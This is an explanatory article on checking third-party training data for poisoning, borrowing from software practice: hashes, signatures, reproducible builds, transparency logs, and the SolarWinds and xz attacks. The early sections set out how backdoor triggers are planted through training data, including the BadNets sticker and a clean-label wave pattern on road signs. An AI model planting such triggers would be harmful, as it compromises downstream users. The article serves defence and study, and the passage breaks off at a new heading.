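# Reproducible builds and signing as a model for checking third-party AI training data for poisoning

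## What would it mean to verify a dataset that someone else made?

People who train machine-learning models often buy their training data, download it from a public host, or collect it from web pages that strangers run. Anyone who can change that data before training can change what the model learns. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to make the model misbehave in a way the attacker wants. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US research programme on hidden behaviour in models, describes the poisoning of web-scale datasets as increasingly practical and urges organisations to vet and verify their data sources.

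Software developers have faced a similar problem for longer, because a program also passes through many hands between its author and its user. To catch changes made along the way, developers publish fingerprints of their files and sign their releases. In some projects, outsiders also rebuild the program from its source code to see whether they get the identical file (a reproducible build). Some security researchers now want similar practices for data. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the security of AI coding tools, calls for developers to sign and record training data and model weights as they already do with software builds. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), from Google, argues that protections designed for code can extend to data. At the time, Google recorded where its datasets came from,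 but those records did not yet show whether anybody had tampered with the data, and the company was still looking into signatures for datasets.

### One dataset, from the road to the buyer

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of labelled road-sign photographs, is small enough to trace from start to finish. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe how they made it in *Man vs. Computer*. They recorded about ten hours of daytime video while driving around Germany in March, October and November 2010. Annotators then marked each sign and its type by hand. This gave 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, or types of sign.

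The team then dropped every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs. Because a car moving slowly past a sign records many nearly identical images, they kept only 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes. Software converted the raw camera output into ordinary colour pictures, and the team split the collection at random into training and test sets.

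The makers' institute at Ruhr-Universität Bochum, INI, published the dataset on its website. In May 2019, INI closed the download section because of heavy traffic and moved the files to an external host. Someone who gets the data today may never visit the institute's site. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.gtsrb*, part of a widely used machine-learning toolkit, downloads the archive from the external host and unpacks it.

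The buyer gets a set of training examples with labels. A training example is one item the model learns from, here a single photograph. Its label is the answer the model should give for it, here the type of sign. According to INI's dataset page, each class has its own folder, which holds the photographs and a table with one row per photograph, listing its file name, size, the position of the sign and the class number. During training, the model predicts a class for each photograph, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring the predictions closer to the labels. For a chatbot that learns from questions and answers, the label can be a whole written answer instead of a class number.

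### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, while a change to one pixel of one photograph gives a completely different one. With a cryptographic hash nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint, so a buyer who knows the right value can check a download of any size by comparing one line of text. PyTorch has a working example. Its code for the road-sign training archive contains the expected value 513f3c79a4c5141765e10e952eaa2478 and checks the download against it. (That value comes from MD5, an old hash function for which researchers have long known how to build pairs of different files with one hash. Newer systems mostly use SHA-256.)

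A hash can only detect changes to the parts of a dataset it covers. When PyTorch loads the training photographs, it takes each label from the folder the photograph is in, so moving a stop sign into a speed-limit folder changes its label without changing the image file. A hash of the whole archive would change, but hashes of the individual images would not. A manifest, which lists a dataset's files or records with the hash of each, therefore has to cover the labels too. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) does this for sound recordings by hashing each recording's identifier, label and files together and then combining all of those hashes into one, so that flipping a single label changes the final value.

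An attacker who can replace the archive on a download page can usually replace the hash printed next to it, so a hash is only useful if the buyer gets it from a trustworthy source. Digital signatures address this problem. The maker holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. A signing program uses the secret key and the file's hash to compute a value that nobody without that key can produce, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the Bochum institute signed its archive, a buyer could confirm that the holder of the institute's key signed exactly these bytes, whichever server delivered them. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat a signature on a model as the publisher's claim that the user has the version the publisher meant to release. A signature on a dataset is the same kind of claim and doesn't show whether the data is safe.

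### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Crude poisoning damages the whole model. If someone assigns random labels to thousands of road signs, the model will do badly on road signs in general, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal such attacks. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works as it should unless the input contains the attacker's trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or a phrase.

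The best-known example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took photographs of American stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto them, labelled the doctored copies as speed-limit signs and trained a model on these together with the normal photographs. The model scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for a model without the doctored copies, so an ordinary accuracy test would have let it through. But it classified about 90% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The yellow square is the trigger, and the learned habit of misreading any stop sign that has one is the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The model took it for a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They removed the note afterwards.)

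Those doctored photographs were dirty-label examples, meaning that the label is wrong for the content. Each showed a stop sign labeled as a speed limit, which a person looking through the folder could have spotted. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, removed that clue by using clean-label examples, whose labels are right for the content and would be accepted by a person checking them. They added a faint wave pattern to a fifth of the German dataset's training photographs of the "speed limit 50" sign and left every label unchanged. When they later added a somewhat stronger wave to other signs, the model classified several of them as "speed limit 50". The attack worked less evenly than the yellow square and often needed a rather strong wave on the signs being classified.

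NIST instead defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. For checking data, it is more useful to define it by whether the example's label is correct, because a buyer can inspect the examples but never sees the attacker. A malicious annotator who could change a label may well prefer to leave it correct.

A wrong label also doesn't prove an attack. In January 2013, after competing teams sent in comments, INI corrected accidental errors in a sister dataset of road scenes. It added six missing signs and changed one wrong class number.

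### Where tampering can happen, and who could do it

Data can change at five points between the world and the buyer's disk.

| Point of tampering | What happens there | How someone could poison the road signs |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The raw material arises and the maker collects it | Put the same sticker on many stop signs before the camera car comes past |
| Labelling | People or programs attach the labels | Mark stop signs that have a sticker as speed limits |
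| Processing | Scripts filter, convert, merge and split the data | Alter the colour conversion so that it adds a faint wave to some photographs |
| Release | The maker packs the finished files, fixes their hash, signs and publishes them | Slip in a doctored folder just before the maker computes the hash |
| Delivery | The published files travel to the buyer through hosts, mirrors and networks | Replace the archive on the download server |

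Other authors divide the chain into slightly different stages. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention poisoning at ingestion, malicious human labellers, tampering during cleaning and compromised hubs. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, list ingestion, annotation, preprocessing and versioning. The boundary between release and delivery needs to be drawn carefully, because a hash can only expose changes made after it was computed.

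Four kinds of attacker matter most. The first is an outsider who controls a web page. The attack happens at the source if the maker copies the page into the dataset, or at delivery if the dataset is a list of links and each buyer downloads the pages separately. The outsider often can't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware collections, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other external methods determine its label. If the dataset also takes its labels from the page, as with photographs and their captions, the outsider controls both the data and the labels.

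A dishonest annotator could tamper with a dataset during the labelling step itself. INI thanks six people by name for help with annotation, which is an unusually short and open list. Having a second person look at each sign helps to some extent. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) describes a larger road-sign collection in which annotators approved images, located signs and classified them in separate steps, so that at least two people saw every sign. Two people will probably object to a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but they have no reason to object to a correctly labelled sign with a faint wave across it.

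An intruder in the seller's systems can access processing and release, and possibly the signing system. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LiteLLM, a software package for AI applications. In early 2026, attackers got into its build and release pipeline and published a version with a backdoor (in the software sense, hidden code that stole passwords and keys). An intruder who controls a pipeline can still produce valid signatures, because the legitimate system does the signing.

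Last, the seller itself may be dishonest. It can tamper with the data at any point up to and including release, and it writes the records a buyer would consult afterwards.

### The comparison with software, in two readings

In software security, an artifact is a finished file or set of files that one party releases and another uses. Chaudhuri and colleagues define a build broadly, as any process that turns input artifacts and settings into output artifacts. Filtering a dataset and training a model both fit that definition, so either can be compared to a software build.

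| Software | First reading: the dataset is the product | Second reading: the model is the product |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Raw data with its labels | The dataset |
| Build | Processing pipeline | Training |
| Program | The finished dataset | The trained model |

Labels belong with the source code in the first reading because people make them. An annotator who repeats the work may not produce the same labels, but someone else can rerun a script that keeps 30 evenly spaced images per sign.

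The second reading is hard to apply to model training. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, because the order of operations on the processors varies and small rounding differences accumulate over millions of steps. A mismatch between two models is therefore not evidence of tampering. They suggest comparing hashes for steps that repeat exactly, such as preprocessing, and using other kinds of evidence for training. By that argument, the first reading is more promising, at least for a buyer who wants a yes-or-no answer.

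Both readings have the same weakness in the top row of the table. Rebuilding a program shows that it matches its source code, which is useful because programmers can read source code and many organisations require them to review it. People rarely review data this way. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that confident human review after every change to a large dataset may be expensive or infeasible, and that datasets often change without getting a new version number. A buyer could confirm that a dataset exactly matches its raw material and still know very little about that material.

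### Three questions a buyer may ask

Hashes and signatures help a buyer check whether a file is the one the maker released, which is mainly a question about delivery. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the data was poisoned. Some image sizes recorded in the German dataset were off by one pixel until January 17, 2011, when INI issued corrected files. A buyer with the older annotations would get a different hash for this harmless reason. What a match shows depends on whose hash the buyer used. The hash in PyTorch shows that the download matches the copy PyTorch's developers chose, which is the maker's file only if they chose correctly.

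Verifying a dataset can mean checking that the maker produced it as stated. A buyer of the road signs might want to know that the 51,840 images were selected from the 144,769 using only the published rules. The hash of the finished archive can't show this. The buyer needs provenance, a record of where the data came from and which steps produced it, preferably backed by an attestation, a signed statement about those inputs and steps. Re-derivation would be better still, with someone other than the maker producing the dataset again from the same raw material and comparing the results.

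The third question is whether the dataset is free of poison. Suppose someone had put yellow stickers on a few dozen German stop signs in 2010, hoping that a model would learn to associate the sticker with "stop" and later brake for any sign that had one. The camera car films the signs with their stickers, the annotators correctly label them as stop signs, the scripts run as described, the institute signs the archive, and the download arrives intact. The answers to the first two questions are yes, even though the stickers are in the photographs.

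## How does rebuilding software independently expose tampering?

To check whether a software maker produced a file as stated, someone else can make the file again, and this works fairly well. Developers write a program as source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine instructions that users download. An attacker who changes the program during that translation leaves the source code unchanged. Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes this kind of independent rebuilding, describes such changes as essentially invisible to the program's developers and users.

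If an attacker adds code during a build, a second party who compiles the same source on another machine should get a file without that code. But a difference between the two files is evidence of tampering only if honest builds of the same source are identical, and by default many aren't.

### What has to stay fixed

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified output files. The source is one exact revision of the code. The environment includes the compiler, the libraries the program depends on, their versions, and any settings that affect the result, such as the computer's language. The instructions are the commands to run. Anyone who claims a program is reproducible has to state which parts of the environment matter and which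 files should match, usually excluding build logs.

A rebuilder therefore needs a detailed record of the original build. Debian, a large free operating system based on Linux, writes one for every package it builds (a package is a file that installs a program). *Reproducible Builds*, by Lamb and Zacchiroli, shows part of the record for black, a tool that formats Python code. The record contains hashes of the source and the finished packages, and lists the exact versions of the build tools, such as release 10.2.0-1 of the compiler. A rebuilder installs those versions, repeats the build and compares the new packages' hashes with the recorded ones.

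### Why honest builds differ

Even with the right versions, two builds can differ because information about the computer ends up in the output or because the build behaves randomly, and most of the causes are mundane.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The compiler or a documentation tool writes the current date into the file | Leave the date out, or make every tool use one agreed date, usually that of the last source change |
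| File order | The operating system lists the files in a folder in no guaranteed order, and the build combines them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Build path | The compiler stores the name of the folder it worked in, such as /home/lamby/tmp | Tell the compiler to store a relative path |
| Locale | Language and region settings change how tools sort words or write dates | Set the same locale for every build |
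| Parallelism | Several tasks run at once and write their results in the order they finish | Sort the results before writing them |
| Randomness | The build uses random numbers, or goes through a table that has no fixed order | Fix the starting value of the random numbers, and sort the table |
| Archive details | The packing program stores the user name and time of whoever packed the files | Store a fixed owner and time |

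Lamb and Zacchiroli call timestamps by far the biggest source of differences between builds. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025), the one large count, attributes only about 15% of reproducibility failures to embedded build dates. It studied Nix, a package system that describes each build in a precise recipe.

Early projects such as Bitcoin and Tor tried to avoid these problems by running every build inside a sealed, standardised environment. This hides the computer's clock and folder names from the build, but it is slow and mostly doesn't help with randomness. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to fix the build so that its surroundings don't affect the result. To test a fix, Debian's testers build each package twice, making the conditions as different as they can, with more than 30 variations. They set the second computer's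 clock 18 months ahead, change its name, language and system kernel, and use a special file system that lists folders in reverse. If the two resulting files still match, the build probably doesn't depend on any of those conditions.

### A vendor and three rebuilders

Suppose a vendor releases an encryption program and publishes the source revision, the compiler version and the build commands. A university, a security company and a hobbyist each fetch that source, install that compiler and run those commands. All three get a file whose hash begins with 1337. The file on the vendor's website has a hash that begins with BAAD. (Lamb and Zacchiroli use the same made-up values in their own illustration.)

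The rebuilders' agreement matters as much as the vendor's mismatch. If all four hashes differed, the most likely explanation would be that the build isn't reproducible. Three identical files from unrelated machines mean that the published recipe produces a single result, at least with that compiler, and that the vendor is distributing something else. A user can refuse the vendor's file without knowing why it differs.

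A mismatch may come from an attack, in which an intruder or the vendor itself added code on the build server or swapped the finished file. It may also be an accident, for example if the vendor used a newer library than the record lists. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of mismatches in 134 published packages and listed 14 kinds, none of them an attack. The most common was different versions of build tools or libraries, followed by release scripts that edit the source or generate extra files.

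A mismatch is therefore more alarming when the program has matched for years, and someone should investigate it that day. One more failure means very little in a collection where half the packages never match.

It also isn't obvious which rebuilders to trust. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that users could accept the hash that at least half of the builders report, so an attacker would have to take over half of them. Users could also set a threshold for agreement in advance. The June 2026 report from Reproducible Builds describes a demonstration for Debian in which the installer requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before it installs a package. It doesn't install the package if any of its dependencies are unconfirmed.

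Investigators then compare the files to find out what differs. Debian's usual tool for this is diffoscope, which unpacks nested archives into individual files, converts machine code and other unreadable formats into text, and shows the differences side by side. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe two builds of a documentation package in which diffoscope found one generated file with the same entries in a different order. That looked like a file-order problem, which sorting would fix. An extra function that opens a network connection would look very different, but an engineer still has to judge whether a difference is harmless.

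### SolarWinds

In December 2020, news broke of an attack on SolarWinds that worked almost exactly like the one in the example. SolarWinds sold Orion, a set of programs for managing computer networks. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US federal government used Orion, and that the attackers had first broken into SolarWinds' development systems on September 4, 2019.

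The attackers placed a program on the build server, so they didn't need to leave any malicious code in the company's stored source. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes the program, which is also called SUNSPOT. Every second, the program checked whether Microsoft's build tool was running. When the tool started work on Orion, SUNSPOT checked that one source file was the version the attackers expected, saved a copy, and put a doctored version in its place. The compiler built the doctored file into Orion, and SUNSPOT restored the original when the build ended. The inserted code switched off compiler warnings around itself so that nothing odd would appear in the build log.

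SolarWinds signed the resulting updates with its own key and sent them to customers, so the signatures were valid. But anyone who had compiled the stored source code on a clean machine would have got a different program. If Orion's build was otherwise reproducible, comparing the two programs would have revealed the inserted code.

Orion's source code was secret, so nobody outside SolarWinds could have rebuilt the software on their own initiative. Lamb and Zacchiroli limit the method to software whose source is widely available. SolarWinds, or an auditor with access to the source, could still have run a second build elsewhere.

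The second build would have had to run on a separate system. Building Orion twice on the infected server would have produced two infected programs, quite possibly identical. The May 2026 report from Reproducible Builds distinguishes two kinds of test for a similar reason. Testers can build a package twice on their own machines, which shows that it can be reproduced, or they can try to recreate the exact file that Debian distributes. Only the second test can reveal that someone has compromised Debian's build system.

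### A compiler that puts its own backdoor back

Rebuilders on separate machines may still use the same compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker first adds code to a compiler's source that inserts a secret password into the system's login program when the compiler compiles it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this code, so the attacker adds a second piece that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces when compiling it. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes both pieces from the source.

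The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But people normally build a new version of a compiler with the old one, and the old one puts the malicious code back each time. If every rebuilder starts from that compiler, they all get the same login program with the secret password, so their hashes match.

David A. Wheeler worked out a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, which he presented in 2005. It needs a second compiler that doesn't contain the same attack. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source S, and the second compiler T. Suppose A is claimed to be the result of compiling S with A itself.

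1. Compile S with T. The result, B, should behave as S prescribes. Its bytes will differ from A's, because T translates source code into machine instructions in its own way.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A.

If A is clean, then A and B are two compiled versions of the same program. They should produce the same output from the same input, so C should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick, B doesn't, because T never inserted it, so C will be clean and will differ from A.

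The method relies on reproducibility, since a compiler that writes the date into its output would fail the comparison even if nobody had tampered with it. T can be slow, and it can even contain some other backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect how it compiles S. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to plant matching code in both compilers, and the defender can choose T from several unrelated ones.

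Another approach, described in Malka (2025), *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, is to start with a very small program, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until the chain produces a modern compiler. In the Guix project, the first program is only 357 bytes long, which leaves very little room to hide anything. Anyone who has a second compiler can in theory detect Thompson's attack, although Malka considers it completely undetectable. Malka also considers the attack extremely complex to carry out.

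### How much software people can rebuild, and who does it

The figures vary enormously between collections.

| Collection | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Debian, next release, May 2026 | 97.2% | Distributed packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs that rebuilders matched exactly |
| Debian, current release, May 2026 | 95.6% | The same |
| Nix, 2024 | Up to 93% | Packages with identical output when researchers built them again |
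| F-Droid (Android apps), published July 2026 | 94% | Apps that still matched, out of those that researchers could still build |
| PyPI (Python packages), published July 2026 | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool | Rebuilds identical to the published file |

The Debian numbers come from Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk by a long-time member of the reproducible-builds effort. The same week, Debian announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that its software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, as well as updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement, added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions, and Levsen explains that older unreproducible packages can stay for now.

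*A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) rebuilt tens of thousands of packages from each of 29 Nix snapshots between 2015 and 2024. The early snapshots were much less reproducible than the recent ones, although Nix had precise build recipes all along. Besides fixing the build environment, developers had to remove dates and other causes of variation. This work also benefits NixOS, the operating system made from these packages.

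The Go programming language has no comparable percentage because the project's main promise covers one product, the official Go compiler and its tools. Since version 1.21, released in 2023, anyone can rebuild them on any kind of computer and get the same files. The project publishes the results of its own rebuilds.

PyPI does so much worse partly because people who publish there build their packages wherever they like and upload the result, while Debian compiles packages on its own servers and keeps the build records. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that PyPI still has no defined way to make builds reproducible, though he thinks one could work without any effort from the people who upload packages.

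To measure how much this lack of records matters, Solarin and colleagues sampled 34,005 packages from PyPI and three similar collections and tried to rebuild them automatically from public information. On both PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript collection, they could rebuild and compare only about half of the packages that lacked a signed record of their origin. Across all four collections, the most common obstacle was that they couldn't tell which revision of the source the author had used. Of the completed rebuilds, 53% to 87% matched, depending on the collection.

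Those matches include files that differ only in packing details or in a short list of items that never run, such as documentation. Jens Dietrich and colleagues, whose work the July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds summarises, also tried a looser comparison on PyPI. It accepted 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds and 78.9% of the other's, counting only rebuilds from equivalent source. The looser comparison greatly reduces false alarms, but someone has to be sure that none of the ignored differences could carry an attack, which is much harder to defend than a claim that the files are identical.

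Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. According to the same report, Denise Nanni and colleagues returned to 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, had once reproduced exactly. They could still build 83% of these versions. In about three quarters of the failures, something the app depended on was no longer available.

A reproducible package protects users only if somebody rebuilds it, and not many people do. Levsen counted five or six installations of the main rebuilding software for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asked the audience to set up more, since otherwise they would have to trust him alone. For Nix, *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that spreads the work among participants. Each participant's computer signs the hash of its finished build and sends it to a shared database, which had received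 more than 150,000 reports. A single central server still collects the reports. Google also rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and other collections.

### The xz backdoor

Rebuilding checks only the step from source to program. If the malicious code is already in the source, every honest rebuilder will compile it and get the same hash. As Levsen puts it, insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure software. *Reproducible Builds* (2024), a sceptical blog post, goes further, saying that reproducible builds have no impact on supply-chain security. That is right about attacks that begin in the source but too strong for an attack like the one on SolarWinds.

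The xz attack of 2024 was somewhere in between. Many Linux systems use xz to compress and unpack files. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan won the trust of the project's maintainer and gained permission to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a software backdoor that would let the attacker run commands on affected computers through ssh, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why ssh had become half a second slower.

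As Malka explains, the attacker had split the backdoor in two. The machine code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing xz, where it did nothing. The instructions that extracted it and built it into the program were only in the release archive, the packed copy of the source that Jia Tan had made and signed. Many Linux distributions built xz from that archive, treating it as the source. A rebuilder who started from the same archive under the same conditions would have reproduced the backdoor exactly and confirmed that the distribution's package was correct.

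Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions, but the two often differ for good reasons. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers this a feature because maintainers can add ready-made manuals and setup scripts to the archive. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* says that poor checking of such differences helped the xz attack, and that checking them by hand across a whole distribution is difficult and tedious. The PostgreSQL database project instead makes the archive itself reproducible, so that anyone can generate it from the repository and compare the two.

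Malka proposed building xz once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the two programs. Harmless extras in the archive, such as manuals and ready-made scripts, shouldn't affect the result, so a difference would be suspicious. When he tried this with the malicious version on NixOS, the programs were identical because the backdoor was meant for other Linux systems and had stayed switched off. After he changed one setting to activate it, the main library file built from the archive was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 from the repository, and it contained a function that researchers already knew from the attack. The check can therefore find a hidden change, but only if the change takes effect on the machine used for the build.

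It also depended on the attacker's choice to leave the extraction instructions out of the repository. Jia Tan could have put them there too, at the risk that another developer would read them. Then the archive would have matched the repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor, and no comparison between them would have found it.

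## What do signatures and public logs add, and does anyone check them?

Most people who install software never rebuild it. They download the finished file and rely on a hash or a signature, if they check anything. Unlike rebuilding, both checks are quick enough to run on every download, but they establish less.

Developers mostly encounter hashes in lockfiles, which list the exact version of every outside package a program needs, usually with its hash. The package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, can then refuse a file whose hash differs. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer pinned it. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019), a plan for protecting packages written in Go, compares this to "trust on first use". The first download goes unchecked, so if it was malicious, the package manager will accept only the malicious file for that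 version from then on.

A hash also doesn't identify who made the file, as Kalu and Davis (2025) point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*. A signature at least identifies the key used to sign the file. They argue that this matters most once a file leaves the registry, the public collection where its maker published it. Companies keep their own copies of packages, volunteers run mirrors, and some organisations carry files on disks into networks with no internet connection. A signature can go with the file to those places, but the registry's password checks and audit records don't. Kalu and Davis include Hugging Face, a large host for models and datasets, among the registries that others mirror.

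A valid signature doesn't show that a file is harmless, and anyone who steals the key can produce valid signatures. How much a signature shows also depends on who signs. Debian signs packages it compiled itself. A registry such as npm signs files that other people built, so its signature shows only that the download matches the upload. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release pushed with a stolen upload token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

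### Four systems that divide the work

Developers have built several systems to get more out of signatures. Four of them fit together, and each deals with a different weakness.

| System | What it adds | Attack it addresses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Update Framework (TUF) | Signed lists of current files, with separate keys for separate jobs | A break-in at the registry's servers | A bad file that the registry accepted in good faith |
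| in-toto | A signed record of each build step | A change to the file between two steps | Malicious code in the original source |
| Sigstore | Signatures tied to an account or build job, in a public log | Loss or theft of long-lived keys | An intruder inside the build job |
| SLSA | Graded requirements for build provenance | Impostor packages and, at higher levels, interference between builds | Malicious source or build instructions |

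TUF's designers assumed that attackers will sooner or later break into a registry. If the registry signs everything with one key that its servers can use at any time, the intruder can use it too. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes how TUF splits the job among four roles:

- The root keys, which their holders keep offline, determine which other keys are valid.
- The targets key signs the list of package files and their hashes.
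- The snapshot key signs a statement of which version of the lists is current.
- The timestamp key, the only one that has to be online, signs a short-lived confirmation that the snapshot is fresh.

An intruder who gets only the timestamp key can confirm that the existing list is current, but can't add a package or change a hash. The intruder also can't hand out an old version with a known flaw, because the snapshot's version number can only go up. Someone who controls only a mirror can hold back updates until the last timestamp expires, when users' computers detect the delay. To distribute malware, the intruder needs the targets key, so the protection depends on the registry keeping that key offline as well.

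TUF can confirm that a file is the one the registry's operators meant to deliver. To find out how the file was made, a user needs records of the earlier steps, and in-toto provides a format for them. The project's owner signs a layout, a document that lists the steps (say, fetch the source, compile, package), the keys allowed to sign for each one, and rules for how the output of one step must match the input of the next. Whoever performs a step records the hashes of its inputs and outputs and signs the record. The user's software then checks that the records connect the named source to the finished file without a gap.

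Nesbitt argues that a layout requiring the release archive to match the public repository would have exposed the xz backdoor. That seems right, although a trusted maintainer who also controls the layout could write a looser rule. A layout can also require two independent parties to build the same source and get matching results, so that software enforces reproducible builds. That requirement could have caught the SolarWinds attack.

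All this signing requires keys, and developers have a poor record of looking after them. PyPI stopped accepting signatures made with PGP, an older signing system, in 2023, because, as Nesbitt explains, almost nobody could verify the ones it had. Sigstore removes the long-lived key:

1. A developer or an automated build job logs in with an existing identity, such as one from GitHub, a site where many projects store their code and run their builds.
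2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key for ten minutes.
3. The developer or job signs the file with that key.
4. The signature and certificate go into Rekor, a public log, and the signer throws the key away.

The user then checks whether Rekor has a signature on this file from the expected identity, such as the release script of a particular GitHub project. Someone has to decide which identity to expect. Sigstore's blog suggests building that decision into package managers, since a registry such as PyPI already records who is in charge of each package.

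SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a user can rely on a provenance record. At build level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't tamper with another or reach the service's signing key. According to the SLSA project's post *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the user trusts every developer who can influence the build at level 2, and the company that runs the service at level 3.

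### How a public log exposes a two-faced server

An attacker who controls a server and its signing key could send a doctored file to one company and the normal file to everyone else. The doctored file would have a valid signature, and nobody outside the company would see it. A transparency log, a public append-only list of releases or signatures, makes this much harder because anyone can check that all users see the same entries.

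Go's checksum database is a log of the hashes of all public Go packages. When a developer adds a public package to a project, the go command looks up the package's hash in this log. The server that keeps the log combines the hashes of neighbouring records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. Changing or removing any record changes this top hash. The server signs the top hash together with the log's size.

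The go command stores the latest signed top hash it has received. At each lookup, it checks that the record is in the log and that the log still contains everything it did when that hash was signed. It doesn't have to download the whole log. In a log of a million records, about 20 hashes are enough to show that a record is included.

An attacker who takes over the database might want to give one company a doctored package. If the attacker puts the false hash in the public log, anyone auditing the log can find it. The attacker could instead create a second version of the log and show it only to the victim. But the victim's computer stores the top hash of that version, so the attacker has to keep showing it to the victim and never to anyone else. If the attacker shows someone the wrong version even once, the go command stops with an error, and the two incompatible top hashes, both signed by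 the server, prove that someone has compromised the server. Users can also fetch the latest top hash through another organisation's server and compare it with their own.

Cox and Valsorda considered asking three or five independent organisations to vouch for each package and accepting a majority. They rejected this because it would cost more and because an attacker who quietly took over a majority could use it selectively without being detected. (Some rebuilding schemes rely on just such a majority, and the objection applies to them too.)

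In Go, a download counts as correct if it is the same code everyone else gets. BoostSecurity Labs' *Don't Go with the flaw* stresses that this doesn't make a package safe. Go's checksum database fetches a package the first time somebody asks for it, so if the code is already malicious, the database will record that version in its log and everyone will get it.

A log also mainly exposes attacks after they happen. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Contrasting Transparent Logs and The Update Framework* (2020) judges TUF better than logs at limiting the damage from a break-in and at recovering from one, and recommends using both. The lab's head helped create TUF. Sigstore combines its logs with TUF, which it uses to distribute its own keys.

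### A test of 25 package managers

These protections work only if the user's software performs the checks. Ryan tested this on 25 popular package managers in October for the security company Trail of Bits (*Package managers have an integrity problem*, 2026). He ran each one with a small sample project in a sealed test system, and sent its network traffic through a program that could rewrite everything the registry delivered. Each package manager still accepted the connection as secure, as it would if someone had broken into the registry itself. The program inserted malicious code into popular packages, and an attack counted as successful if the sample project ran that code. Ryan tested projects with and without a lockfile, using default commands.

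| Result | Checking a file's integrity | Checking signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every package by default | 2 (Go, vcpkg) | 1 (Go) |
| Checks if the project has a lockfile | 9, including npm, Cargo and uv | Not applicable |
| Checks after extra set-up | 5, including pip and Conda | 6, including npm and Maven |
| Doesn't check, or checks incompletely | 9, including Maven and R | 9, including pip and uv |
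| Has no signatures to check | Not applicable | 9, including Cargo and vcpkg |

The nine package managers in the second row protect a project only from the second download onwards, because somebody has to create the lockfile first. Pip, the standard installer for Python packages, is more worrying because Ryan lists it among the programs whose signature checking is missing or incomplete, even though PyPI has offered signed attestations since November 2024. npm now produces signed provenance automatically for many packages, but its installer checks signatures only after extra configuration.

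Ryan used beginner set-ups, so a careful company could do better than the table suggests. He also assumed that attackers could take over any public-facing server but not the private signing keys behind it, an assumption that favours signatures. The results don't show how many developers keep lockfiles or turn on the optional checks. Most intruders still go after developers instead of using the kind of attack he simulated, but he expects them to turn to registries if developers become harder targets.

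In *Signatures are like backups*, Gaynor lists warning signs that a signing system won't help anyone, such as documentation that explains at length how to sign but barely mentions how to verify. By that standard, much of the effort in software has been misdirected toward signing rather than verification.

### Malicious releases from legitimate accounts

Even perfect checking wouldn't have stopped some of the most serious attacks of 2026, because the malicious files came through the proper channel.

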